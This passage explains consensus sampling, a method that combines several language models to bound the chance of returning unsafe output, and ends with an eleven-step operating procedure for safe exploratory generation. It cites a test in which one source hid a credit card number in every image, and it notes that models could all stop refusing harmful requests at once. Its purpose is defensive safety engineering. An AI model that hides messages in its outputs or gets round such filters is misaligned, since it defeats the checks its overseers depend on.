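2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to $y$, and sort these from the lowest, $p_{(1)}(y)$, to the highest, $p_{(k)}(y)$.
3. Accept $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y)}$$

4. If $y$ fails, go back to the first step. After $R$ failures, abstain.

The table gives three invented candidates for $k=3$ and $s=2$, with probabilities in arbitrary tiny units.

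| Candidate | Model A | Model B | Model C | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar output | 4 | 3 | 2 | 83% |
| Novel output that A favours | 100 | 1 | 1 | 3% |
| Hidden message from C | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | 100 | nearly 0 |

The safety guarantee follows from the acceptance rule. The chance of drawing $y$ in a round is the average of all $k$ probabilities. Multiplying it by the chance of acceptance cancels that average and leaves the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities. This can't be greater than the average over any particular $s$ models, including the safest ones. Over $R$ rounds, the probability of returning something from any set $U$ of unsafe outputs is therefore at most

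$$R \times \text{the average probability of } U \text{ under the } s \text{ safest models}$$

The guarantee holds even if nobody can say which outputs belong to $U$. The chance of abstaining is $(1-Z)^R$, where $Z$ is now the sum of the $s$-lowest averages over all possible outputs. More rounds reduce abstention but weaken the safety limit. If two safe models out of three overlap by 20%, $Z$ is at least 0.1. It then takes 22 rounds to guarantee an abstention rate below 10%, and the risk could be 22 times that of the safe models. This is acceptable if the safe models' risk is one in a million, but not if it is 1%.

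Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every image. The method never returned one of these images. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%. The test was also unusually favourable, because the two safe sources were the same model and so overlapped completely.

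Separately trained models overlap much less, especially on long outputs. Suppose one model always gives each of two possible next tokens a 50% probability, while another gives them 60% and 40%. Their distributions overlap by 90% for one token, about 31% for 100 tokens and 0.1% for 1,000. Real models may overlap more, because they tend to continue whatever style a text has adopted. But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may have very little overlap.

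Consensus sampling is a poor fit for novelty-seeking generation. The models are least likely to agree on novel outputs, and when only one model favours an output, the rule can't tell whether it is a good idea or harmful. It also gives little protection against the faults that exploration causes. If every model runs at a high temperature and 20% of its outputs are broken, even the safest models have a 20% risk, and with five rounds the upper limit on risk is 100%. The models could also all stop refusing harmful requests at the same time.

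The method works better for short, tightly specified outputs, such as chemical formulas, when the concern is that one model might be compromised. Kalai and colleagues suggest increasing the overlap between the output distributions by having large models write short hints for a small trusted model, which then writes the output. A novelty-seeking system could put its new ideas in the hints, but the more the hints differ, the less the distributions overlap.

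### An operating procedure

1. Decide the maximum exploration strength. Use the highest strength that passes the coherence and refusal tests and still increases the number of novel good outputs after filtering. For designs, also decide whether to use barrier functions or verifier-constrained expansion.
2. Decide whether to explore for each prompt. If the model would refuse under greedy decoding, return the refusal and stop.
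3. Decide how many draws each request may have. Base the limit on labelled outputs, and stop before the extra accepted outputs become mostly bad.
4. During generation, decide whether to continue. Use greedy decoding at tokens that a tested risk classifier flags, and stop a text when it turns into noise or starts to loop.
5. Decide whether each finished output passes. Check readability first, then safety, then validity, using thresholds calibrated on accepted exploratory outputs. Don't reject an output only because it is unfamiliar.
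6. Decide what to do with each failure. Resample broken or invalid outputs. If the guard model flags an output as harmful, stop sampling for that prompt, return a refusal and send serious cases to a person.
7. Decide which accepted output to return. Choose at random, or from the more novel half, instead of always taking the most novel or the highest-scoring one.
8. If no draw passes, decide between the ordinary output and no answer. Check the ordinary output in the same way, and abstain if a mistake would do more harm than a missing answer.
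9. Decide what people will read. Include serious flags, outputs that needed many draws, and random samples of both accepted and rejected outputs.
10. Decide whether the run may continue. If the fixed panel or the sample from the live search shows more broken or harmful outputs, return to the last approved settings while someone finds the cause.
11. After any change to the model, sampler, filter or kind of prompt, decide which tests to repeat. At a minimum, measure the filter's error rates again, separately for familiar and novel outputs.
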